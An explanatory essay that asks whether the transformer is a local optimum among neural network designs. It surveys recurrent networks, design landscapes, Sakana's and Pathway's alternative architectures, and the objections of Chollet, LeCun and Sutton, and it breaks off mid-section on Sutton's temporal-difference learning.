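# Are current neural networks a local optimum, and how could better architectures be found?

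## What it would mean for neural networks to be a local optimum

Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Most of these networks use one design, the transformer, which a group working mainly at Google published in 2017. Engineers have since improved it in many small ways, but a very different design might still do better. A design is a local optimum if it beats everything that closely resembles it but loses to something very different. If the transformer is a local optimum, small refinements will not lead researchers to the better design, and they will have to try several changes at once.

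### Networks, loss and training

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The network learns the weights during training. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and which parts training may change.

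Training needs a number to drive down, and that number is the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the piece that actually came next, the loss on that piece is $-\log p$, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would raise the average loss, and moves the weight slightly the other way:

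$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla F(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $F$ is the average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats this step many times. Engineers choose among several versions of the rule, called optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small batch of examples at a time, and Adam also scales the step separately for each weight. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

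### How a recurrent network and a transformer process a sentence

In the sentence "The letters that my aunt kept in the drawer were old," a model has to connect the verb with "letters" to predict "were" rather than "was", although "drawer" is closer.

A recurrent network works through the sentence from left to right and carries a running summary, the hidden state. At each word it computes a new state from the old state and the new word. Simple versions learn poorly over long stretches of text, and in 1995 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which adds a memory cell with gates. In the standard form that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out, the cell follows the rule

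$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

where $z_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current word and its own last output, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. A trained LSTM might use one entry of the cell to mark a plural subject. The input gate would open at "letters", and the forget gate would then stay near 1 for the seven words up to "drawer", so that the mark survives. A third gate controls how much of the cell reaches the output.

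A transformer has no running summary. It computes three lists of numbers for every word, a query, a key and a value, and compares the query of each word with the keys of the others. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The divisor, in which $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the comparison scores from growing too large. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output for each word is an average of the values, weighted by those shares. The query from "drawer" can match the key from "letters" in a single step, whatever the distance between them. When the model generates text, a mask blocks attention to later words. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel and then applies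 a small ordinary network to every position. Attention does not take word order into account, so the designers added a code for each word's position to the input.

This difference affects how well each design suits parallel hardware. For a text of $n$ words, a recurrent layer needs on the order of $n$ sequential steps, while an attention layer needs a fixed number and can handle all positions of a training text at once. However, attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. It takes about $n^2 d$ operations, compared with $nd^2$ for a recurrent layer, where $d$ is the number of values that represent a word. With $d = 512$, as in the original base model, and ignoring constant factors, attention needs roughly a thirteenth as many operations as recurrence for a 40-word sentence and ten times as many for a 5,120-word text.

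### Local optima in a space of designs

The idea of a design landscape comes from biology. In 1932, Sewall Wright proposed picturing every possible genotype as a place and its fitness as the height of the ground there. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a neighbour as a genotype that differs in exactly one position, and a greedy walk as one that always moves to the fittest neighbour. *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes* (Lobo, Miller and Fontana, 2004) applies the idea to technology, where firms mostly search close to what they already know how to build.

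Each point in the space of neural networks is a full list of design choices. Its neighbourhood consists of the designs researchers can reach by making one change of the kind they would ordinarily try. A design is a local optimum if no other design in its neighbourhood scores better, although one further away may.

Suppose a laboratory can independently keep or replace its current architecture, optimiser and hardware, which gives eight possible designs.

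| Architecture | Optimiser | Hardware | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 10 |
| new | old | old | 7 |
| old | new | old | 9 |
| old | old | new | 7 |
| new | new | old | 8 |
| new | old | new | 9 |
| old | new | new | 8 |
| new | new | new | 15 |

A laboratory that starts at 10 and changes one thing at a time gets scores of 7, 9 and 7, so it rejects all three changes. Testing pairs does not help, since no pair scores above 9. To reach 15, the laboratory must make all three changes at once or accept two scores below 10 in a row. Accepting only one is not enough. If the laboratory buys the new hardware, drops to 7, and then takes the best single step, it will return to the old hardware. Only after a second change does the best single step lead to 15.

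The trap exists because the choices interact. The new architecture lowers the score by three points on the old hardware (10 to 7) but raises it by two on the new (7 to 9), and the effect of the new hardware depends on the architecture in the same way. If the effects simply added up, all three changes together would score 10 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 3, and the old design would be the best of the eight. More generally, if no two neighbours tie, a landscape can have several peaks only when some pair of choices interacts like this, with each change reversing whether the other helps or hurts, a result that Srivastava and colleagues review. Such reversals do not guarantee several peaks.

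Architectures and optimisers interact in practice. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) reports that SGD performs about as well as Adam on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, but much worse on transformers. Anyone who had tested a transformer with SGD, the usual optimiser for image networks, would probably have underrated the architecture.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, measured a case that looks much like the invented one. They trained an older convolutional network, ResNet50, and a later one, ConvNeXt, which borrows features from transformers, for one pass over a large image collection, and tuned each combination of network and optimiser separately. ConvNeXt with Adam reached a training loss of 5.955. Switching only the optimiser to SGD gave 6.880 and switching only the architecture to ResNet50 gave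 6.133, both worse, but switching both gave 5.337. They also tested three designs part of the way between the two networks, and all of these did worse than 5.955 under either optimiser, so smaller steps would not have helped. The better combination here is the older one, so a distant design need not be new. These are training losses at one batch size, and in most of their settings they found that larger batches shift the advantage towards Adam, so the landscape itself changes with the training set-up.

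Whether a design is a local optimum also depends on what counts as a single change. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) gives an example in which two choices form a trap and a third opens a way round it. Looking at the first two alone would suggest a local optimum that does not exist when the third is included. Lobo and colleagues add that a search that accepts changes that neither help nor hurt can reach a design from which improvement is possible again. Another option is to change many things together, which *Architectural search* (2016), a study of product design, notes is helpful when components depend strongly on one another. But the number of designs to consider grows quickly. A design with 20 two-way choices has 20 neighbours that differ by one change, 190 that differ by two and 1,140 that differ by three.

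### Why this differs from local minima in training

People often confuse the landscape of architectures with the landscape of training. In the training landscape, each point is one setting of all the weights, the height is the loss, and the architecture is fixed. A local minimum is a setting from which no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of neural networks, thought that researchers took the danger of getting stuck at a local minimum too lightly and that it would grow with the size of the problem.

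Much of the later theory is more encouraging. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) surveys proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, the loss has no bad basins if the network's last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. A bad basin is a region that contains no global minimum and that one can leave only by increasing the loss. Flat regions with high loss can still exist, even in arbitrarily wide networks. Language models have far fewer units than training examples, so these proofs explain only part of why training works.

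Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, show the effect of width at a very small scale. They trained one network to imitate another that had 17 hidden units, starting from 10,000 random points. The learner reached the perfect solution from 13% of the starts when it had 17 hidden units, 59% when it had 18, and 99.6% when it had 19. These are two-layer networks with random inputs, so the percentages will not carry over to large models, but the trend matches the general experience that wide networks are easier to train.

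None of this bears on whether the architecture is good. Training an LSTM perfectly produces the best LSTM of that size for the training data, but adjusting its weights can't turn it into a transformer.

### Three versions of the question

The narrowest version of the question is whether the transformer is a local optimum among neural networks. The alternatives to it still learn their weights by gradient descent but have a different architecture. A wider version is whether gradient-trained networks are themselves a local optimum among learning methods, so that the better alternative is trained in another way or is not a neural network at all. The field has changed its preferred learning method before. Sun and colleagues recall that researchers once preferred methods such as support vector machines, whose training they could analyse as a convex problem, which has no bad local minima. The two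 versions can have different answers, because the transformer could be the best gradient-trained network while a quite different method beats all such networks.

The answer to either version can also depend on how designs are measured. Most comparisons use the loss that a design reaches for a given amount of compute, but one could instead fix the number of training examples. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a survey of transformer variants, point out that the transformer builds in few assumptions about the structure of its data. This makes it flexible but also prone to overfit small datasets, meaning that it fits the examples it has seen but does badly on new ones. A design that does worse than the transformer when data are plentiful may therefore do better on a small dataset. Designs could also be compared by energy use. The joules that a model uses depend on the chip as well as on the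 arithmetic, so new hardware could change the ranking even if every design's FLOP count stayed the same.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

People who worry about local optima usually cite what happened to the LSTM. Researchers worked on it for two decades. They added a forget gate, then "peephole" connections that let the cell influence its own gates, and later developed a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit.

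Greff and colleagues then tested the LSTM's close neighbours by building eight variants, each of which differed from the standard LSTM in exactly one respect. They ran 5,400 experiments on speech, handwriting and music, tuning each variant separately. No variant was significantly better. Removing the forget gate or the function that limits the cell's output clearly hurt performance on all three tasks, whereas removing the peepholes, or tying the input gate to the forget gate, made no significant difference. The LSTM was therefore a local optimum within this small neighbourhood, though a few of its neighbours were about as good.

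Careful tuning still improved results. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned an LSTM with 24 million weights to a perplexity of 58.3 on a standard text collection, compared with 78.4 for a 2014 LSTM of the same size. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and 58.3 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 58 equally likely words.) Two newer recurrent designs of that size, tuned in the same way, did worse, at 62.2 and 59.7.

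That was in July 2017, a month after the transformer appeared. The transformer's base version beat a leading recurrent system on English-to-German translation with about a seventh of the training compute. In an October 2025 talk, according to VentureBeat, Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, asked how much time people would have spent improving recurrent networks had they known it was coming.

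The precedent shows that a design can hold up in a careful test against neighbouring designs and still be displaced soon afterwards. It is weaker evidence that reaching the better design required passing through worse ones. Vaswani and colleagues note that attention was already widely used by 2017, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. The transformer can be read as the next step, with recurrence removed. But that step had to combine several changes, because without recurrence the network needed position codes to represent word order.

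## The view that research is stuck on the transformer

Llion Jones asked his question about recurrent networks as a warning about the transformer, in a talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025. Jones is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that works on alternatives. He thinks that researchers keep refining the transformer and hardly look for anything better because it already works well enough.

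### Jones's argument

Jones borrowed the terms "exploit" and "explore" from the study of search algorithms. An algorithm exploits when it improves the best solution found so far, and explores when it tries solutions of unknown value. If it exploits too much, it gets stuck at a local optimum. Jones told the audience that AI research is "almost certainly in that situation right now," according to VentureBeat.

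Jones blamed pressure first. Investors want returns, and anyone doing standard AI research has to assume three or four other groups are working on much the same idea, so people rush their papers and choose safe projects. A researcher hired for a million dollars a year feels they need to prove their worth quickly. The transformer, by contrast, came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches at Google, and Jones recalled no pressure from management to work on any particular project.

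His other explanation was the transformer's success. He said the technology is so powerful and flexible that it has "stopped us from looking for better", and that a worse one would have sent more people looking. This would explain how a field could get stuck without anyone making an obvious mistake. The first rough version of a new design has to compete with a design that thousands of people have tuned for years, and a sensible researcher who sees it lose will usually drop it.

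The total amount of exploration may not have fallen, even if the share of researchers doing it has. If a field grows tenfold while the share of its people who try new designs drops from 20% to 5%, the number trying new designs is still two and a half times what it was. Jones argued from his experience of the field, which is better evidence about the share than about the total.

Jones does not want work on transformers to stop. In the same talk he said that it would bring a lot of value in the coming years, and that the field had enough money and talent to do other work too. MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026) describes an investor's event in March 2026 at which he said that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and pointed to the progress of coding agents. He also thinks too few researchers work on learning from less data and generalizing to new situations. He said that a 16-year-old learns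 to drive with perhaps a millionth of the data that a self-driving car needs, and can then drive in other countries, whereas a car trained in California cannot drive in Paris. This comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning to see and move. Even if the gap is as large as Jones thinks, the cause could be how we train networks rather than their architecture.

### Tworek and the cost of trying

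Jerry Tworek reached a similar view while working at OpenAI. He joined in 2019, worked on its reasoning models and announced his departure in January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). The Decoder reported that he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought was no longer possible there, and that he complained that all the major companies were building nearly identical technology. He then founded Core Automation. The company aims to develop new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers, with AI agents doing much of the research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

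He explains his reasoning in a later interview, which 许 summarises and translates into Chinese in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*. Tworek thinks that the architecture itself is now what holds back faster progress, and that a new laboratory training transformers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic is bound to lose.

Tworek thinks nobody has replaced the transformer because trying alternatives took too much work and compute. A researcher with a new design first had to write difficult code. If a small test went well, the next step needed a great deal of compute and a team, and both needed approval. Many ideas were abandoned along the way, or the transformer improved so fast that they no longer looked worthwhile. Coding agents have now made the first step easy. Tworek points out that a laboratory moves thirty times faster if an experiment takes a day instead of a month. He does not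 think that agents are good at open-ended exploration yet, and he expects human researchers to matter for at least two more years. He is looking for a design that would keep learning while people use it.

This is a better argument for trying more designs than for expecting one of them to win. Agents make small experiments easier to write, but a large training run needs as much arithmetic as before. Agents also help people improve transformers, so a challenger has to match transformers that are improving faster too. Core Automation hasn't yet produced a result that could settle the question. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* puts the company's confirmed funding at roughly $100 million and notes that it has no shipped product.

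### What a narrow search can tell us

Even if Jones and Tworek are right that few people have seriously looked for a better design, there may not be one close by, or one at all.

Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Say the chance that a findable better design exists is 50%, and that if it exists, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. After three failed attempts the chance that it exists is

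$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^3}{0.5\times 0.8^3+0.5}\approx 0.34$$

and after twenty it is about 1%. So it matters a lot whether the field has made three serious attempts or twenty, and a narrow search does weaken the reply that somebody would have found the better design by now. But with no attempts at all the chance is still 50%, exactly where it started. Neglect can keep the possibility open, but it cannot make it more likely.

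The people making the argument also have something to gain from it. Jones, Tworek and Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of Pathway, all run companies that look for alternatives. Stamirowska told the podcaster Ben Lorica that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience" (*What Comes After Transformers?*, 2026). All three may well have started or joined their companies because they already believed this, so their interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to what their designs can do than to what they say about the field. Sakana and Pathway have both published designs that others can examine.

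### Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine began when an employee proposed it and Jones gave him or her a week to explore the idea. In most artificial neural networks a neuron's output depends only on its present input. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, gave each neuron a short history and its own small network for reading it. Their model works in internal steps called ticks, which do not correspond to words or video frames, so it can spend 50 ticks on a single still image. Each tick goes as follows:

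1. A network that all the neurons share, the synapse model, combines their current outputs with whatever the model has just read from the input. It produces one new signal for each neuron.
2. Each neuron adds this signal to its recent history (the last 25 signals, in the version for photographs). Its private network turns the history into the neuron's next output.
3. The model takes selected pairs of neurons and computes how closely their outputs have moved together so far. This is their synchronisation.
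4. A table of learned weights turns some of these synchronisation values into an answer. Another table turns others into an attention query, which determines what the model reads from the input at the next tick.

For neurons $i$ and $j$ at tick $t$, the synchronisation is

$$S_{ij}^t=\frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}\,z_i^\tau z_j^\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}}}$$

where $z_i^\tau$ is the output of neuron $i$ at tick $\tau$, and $r_{ij}$ is a learned number that sets how quickly old ticks fade. Take three ticks with no fading. Two neurons that both produce 1, −1, 1 have a synchronisation of $3/\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$. If the second neuron produces 1, 1, 1 instead, the value is only 0.58. Every one of these neurons ends at 1, so a model that looked only at the last tick could not tell the two cases apart.

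The whole Continuous Thought Machine still learns by gradient descent, so it is an alternative to the transformer but not to gradient-trained networks in general. For each example, training averages the loss at two ticks, the one where the loss was lowest and the one where the model was most certain.

Darlow and colleagues tested their model mainly against LSTMs and networks without recurrence. One task was to find a route of up to 100 steps through a picture of a 39-by-39 maze. Their model, with 32 million weights, learned to do this well, while the best LSTM, with 42 million, began to fail after about 20 steps. Another task was to track whether the number of minus signs in a list of 64 values was odd or even. Some of the model's runs reached 100% accuracy, against 67% for the best LSTM configuration. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, the model and the LSTMs did about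 equally well. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the model used a large conventional network to extract the image features and named the right class 72.5% of the time, which Darlow and colleagues say is not competitive with the best systems.

They had not tried the model on language. They say its main limitation is that the ticks have to run in order, so training cannot process them in parallel, which is a poor fit for current hardware.

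In October 2026, a Sakana team that again included Jones published a comparison with a transformer. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trained several designs three times each on 39-by-39 mazes and counted the mazes each design solved completely.

| Design | Mazes solved (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.7% ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 2.7% ± 1.7 |
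| Continuous Thought Machine | 37.4% ± 38.7 |
| Continuous Memory Machine | 61.6% ± 35.0 |

The Continuous Thought Machine beat the transformer by a wide margin on average, but the standard deviation of its score was larger than the mean, so the result depended heavily on the random starting point. The transformer was a plain one without recurrence, and its score is not evidence of how a transformer would do if it could write out intermediate steps, as today's reasoning models do.

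The same experiments showed that the Continuous Thought Machine had a weak memory. When the task was to repeat 100 short lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.31. A model that always output zero would score 0.33, so the Continuous Thought Machine had retained almost nothing. The transformer's error was close to zero.

Sakana's remedy, the Continuous Memory Machine, adds a long-term memory. At every tick, a small transformer processes this memory together with the neurons' recent signals and updates both. The new design did better than the plain transformer at sorting, with a loss of 0.004 against 0.027, but it is hard to call it a replacement for the transformer because it contains one. The older idea of neurons with histories still contributes something. When Regan and colleagues replaced those neurons with an LSTM but kept the memory and the small transformer,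 the share of mazes solved fell to 2.1%.

It is also uncertain how much of the original model's "thought" is specific to the problem it is given. Darlow and colleagues had described its attention moving over a photograph from one salient feature to the next. Thomas Hannagan, a researcher at the carmaker Stellantis, examined the ImageNet model that Sakana had released. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), he reports that accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 67.5% when he gave each image the attention queries that the model had computed for a different image. It fell to 48.0% when he instead froze the query at its first value. So the movement of attention matters, but most of it follows a routine that is the same for every image. The model also barely used its learned fading. Darlow and colleagues found meaningful decay in only 3 of the 8,196 pairs behind its answers. At least on photographs,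 then, the model makes less use of timing than its design allows. It may make more use of timing on mazes, where about 3% of the pairs had meaningful decay.

### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

Pathway's design competes more directly with the transformer because it is a language model. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) starts from Hebbian learning, an old idea about the brain that a connection grows stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. The model has two kinds of connection. Gradient descent sets the slow ones during training, and they then stay fixed. The fast ones change while the model reads and serve as its memory of the text so far.

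A model with $n$ neurons has $n^2$ possible fast connections, which is too many to store. At 32,768 neurons there would be more than a billion. The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained therefore compresses them, keeping 256 numbers per neuron in each layer. When it reads word $t$, a layer first works out which neurons are active, a list $x_t$ in which no entry is negative. It then reads from its memory. Leaving out the adjustment for word position, the result is

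$$a_t=\sum_{\tau<t}(x_\tau\cdot x_t)\,v_\tau$$

Here $v_\tau$ is the content the layer stored at an earlier word $\tau$, and $x_\tau\cdot x_t$ measures how much the active neurons at the two words overlap. In the sentence about the aunt's letters, the layer retrieves more of the content stored at "letters" if "drawer" and "letters" share more active neurons. The layer uses the retrieved content to determine which active neurons pass a signal on. It then adds the current word's content to the memory. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time.

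The Dragon Hatchling uses attention without the softmax, usually called linear attention. Dropping the softmax lets a layer add all earlier words into one table of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps separate keys and values for every word, so its memory grows with the text. The Dragon Hatchling also uses the same weights in every layer. Leaving a local optimum may require making several changes at once, as this design does. But it still keeps attention, layers and gradient descent, and is closer to the transformer than its biological vocabulary suggests.

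Kosowski and colleagues compared the Dragon Hatchling with a transformer modelled on GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. On a translation task, a version with extra gates matched the transformer at every size they tested. They also report that the Dragon Hatchling generally learns more from each piece of text, which would matter where data are scarce.

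The comparison held the number of weights and the training data equal, but not the compute. An ordinary transformer uses each of its layer weights once per word. The Dragon Hatchling reuses the same weights in every layer, so with ten layers a simple implementation does about ten times as much arithmetic per weight. Skipping the inactive neurons could save some of that. Even so, the tie at equal size doesn't yet show that the Dragon Hatchling matches the transformer at equal compute, and a billion weights is small compared with leading language models.

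Pathway's most striking result so far is on a much narrower task, the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 150 million weights that stores the examples in its memory and refines its answer over repeated internal steps, without writing out any reasoning. With two attempts allowed per puzzle, it solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%, for about $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.040 each. After OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, Luna still cost about eleven times as much as Pathway's system.

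That is an impressively low price for the score, but much of the gap may have nothing to do with architecture. Pathway trained its system only on ARC-style puzzles, while GPT 5.6 Luna is a general language model. The costs are also not fully comparable, because Pathway calculated its own from hardware time and OpenAI's is a selling price. A more informative comparison would be with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles.

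The system also has trouble going beyond its examples. In one test, it had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly always right with up to five bars, but it solved 8 of 24 problems with seven bars and only 1 of 24 with eight. When Engdahl and colleagues added an example with eight bars, it solved 13 of 24, so the difficulty lay partly in extrapolating and partly in carrying out the longer sort.

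Researchers from the Polish AI project Bielik and from New York University, who also co-wrote the paper, reproduced the 29.5% score without access to the system's weights. Pathway has published code for the original Dragon Hatchling but keeps the newer system's exact update rules and full training recipe secret, so other laboratories cannot rebuild it and train it alongside a transformer.

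## The view that gradient-trained networks are the wrong foundation

The Continuous Thought Machine and the Dragon Hatchling both learn by gradient descent, and some researchers think such architectures change too little. François Chollet objects to fitting a smooth function to data at all. Yann LeCun objects to what today's models have to predict, and Richard Sutton objects that they stop learning before anyone uses them. A further objection concerns backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients. These criticisms are largely independent, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

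### Chollet: short programs instead of fitted curves

Chollet created the ARC puzzles on which Pathway tested its system. He and Mike Knoop founded the laboratory Ndea to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces a set of examples. In its founding statement, Ndea contrasts this with deep learning, which it describes as interpolating between data points in a continuous space. A fitted function can be accurate near its examples and wrong further away, whereas a program that sorts bars by height works for any number of bars. Pathway's system had trouble with longer rows of bars, which is the kind of weakness Chollet has in mind.

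The learner searches over programs built from a list of basic operations. A standard way to score a program $p$ on examples $D$ is by total description length:

$$\text{score}(p)=L(p)+L(D\mid p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write the program, and $L(D\mid p)$ is the number needed to correct its mistakes on the examples. The preferred program is the one with the lowest total. *Deep learning as program synthesis* traces the preference for short programs to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s.

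Suppose the examples map [3, 1, 2] to [1, 2, 3] and [9, 4] to [4, 9], and that each operation or number takes 4 bits. The program "sort" takes 4 bits and gets both lists right. "Reverse" also takes 4 bits but gets the first list wrong, so it needs another 12 bits for the three correct numbers, or 16 in total. A program that just stores both answers needs at least 20 bits for the five numbers and gives no answer for a new list.

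The difficulty is finding the program. With 16 operations to choose from, there are about a million five-step programs and about 1.1 trillion ten-step programs. Changing one operation can also make a program fail completely, so gradient descent usually has no slope to follow. Ndea wants a neural network to guide the search, and regards deep learning and program synthesis as equally important. If the network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain.

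Chollet gave a more ambitious version in a March 2026 podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of the interview, he wants to replace the fitted curve with the shortest symbolic model of the data, and calls the procedure for finding it "symbolic descent".

Results on Chollet's own puzzles are some evidence against this view. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to beat the ARC prize. Two months later OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though the programmer Simon Willison estimated that this cost over a million dollars. Agents trained with reinforcement learning later saturated ARC-AGI-2 as well, according to Summify.

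Chollet's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that o3 seemed to be searching over chains of thought, in effect searching for a program written in ordinary language. He called this speculation at the time. If he is right, program search may well be necessary, but a transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to do it, which weakens the case for a new foundation. *Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further, suggesting that gradient descent may itself find programs, which the network stores in its weights, in which case the disagreement would be mostly about efficiency.

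Chollet's side has better evidence on efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver that has no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples well. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger regard their solver as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

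Coloured grids suit this approach because a person can list many of the useful operations in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for photographs or conversation. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys a compromise in which programs can contain neural networks and the learner combines symbolic search with gradient-based optimisation.

### LeCun: predicting representations instead of words or pixels

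LeCun, who developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said that language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a keynote that September, he advised computer-vision researchers to give up both generative models and language models (edited Chinese transcript in 雷峰网, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

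One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which at two or three bytes each comes to nearly $10^{14}$ bytes. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. Over 16,000 waking hours, this gives

$$2\times10^{6}\times16{,}000\times3{,}600\approx1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

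LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in as much visual data as there is public text on the internet. (The transcript has 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours. A figure of 16,000, or eleven hours a day, fits his total.) The comparison is less informative than it looks because two successive glances at a wall are nearly identical. People born blind lack this visual data but also learn to reason.

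His argument about prediction is stronger. When a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame does not contain that information. A model that must predict every pixel will use capacity on details that nobody could foresee. Language models avoid part of the problem because they can give a probability to every possible next token, whereas no model can list every possible next image.

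LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part instead of the part itself. Training on video works roughly as follows:

1. The training program hides part of a clip. Call the visible part $x$ and the hidden part $y$.
2. An encoder network turns $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation, and a second encoder does the same for $y$.
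3. A predictor network tries to work out the representation of $y$ from that of $x$, given a note $z$ of which part is missing.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the prediction closer to the target.

In one common form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert g(f_\theta(x),z)-f_{\bar\theta}(y)\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ and $f_{\bar\theta}$ are the encoders and $g$ is the predictor. The encoder can drop whatever it cannot predict, such as the exact movement of leaves, and keep the position of a car.

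There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders output zero for every clip, the prediction is always perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to send no gradient into the second encoder and make it a slow copy of the first:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$$

With $m=0.99$, each step moves its weights one per cent of the way towards the first encoder's. This usually works, although the constant output still has zero loss. Another remedy adds a penalty when an output varies too little across a batch of clips, for example $\max(0,1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the output's standard deviation. The penalty is 1 for an output of 0, 0, 0, 0 on four clips and 0 for an output of −1, 1, −1, 1. A further penalty on correlations between outputs stops the encoder from copying one varying output into all the others. In late 2025 Randall Balestriero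 and LeCun proposed LeJEPA, which instead pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

A robot can use such a model to plan by predicting the representation that each of several action sequences would lead to, then picking the sequence whose result is closest to the representation of its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That is good for so little robot data, but far from reliable. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that later work from LeCun's circle supported the choice of prediction target but showed that current models remain brittle.

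V-JEPA 2 is itself a transformer trained by gradient descent. LeCun's criticism therefore applies to the training objective, and he could be entirely right even if the architecture stays the same. The objective may not have to change either. A model that predicts words or pixels can form abstract representations in its inner layers, and the companies that build video generators are betting that this will be enough for a model to learn physics. LeCun accepts that current systems write code and win mathematics contests. His best evidence comes from household robots and fully self-driving cars, where progress has been slower.

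### Sutton: learning that does not stop

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. He doubts that language models are the right basis for intelligence, although many people cite his 2019 essay in support of scaling up current methods. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He thinks they have no real goal, so they get no feedback from the world on whether they did the right thing.

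Sutton wants an agent to learn from every moment of its life. The central method, temporal-difference learning, compares two successive predictions. Let $V(s)$ be the agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive from situation $s$ onwards. After an action brings reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, the agent computes a surprise $\delta$ and updates its weights:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla V(s)$$

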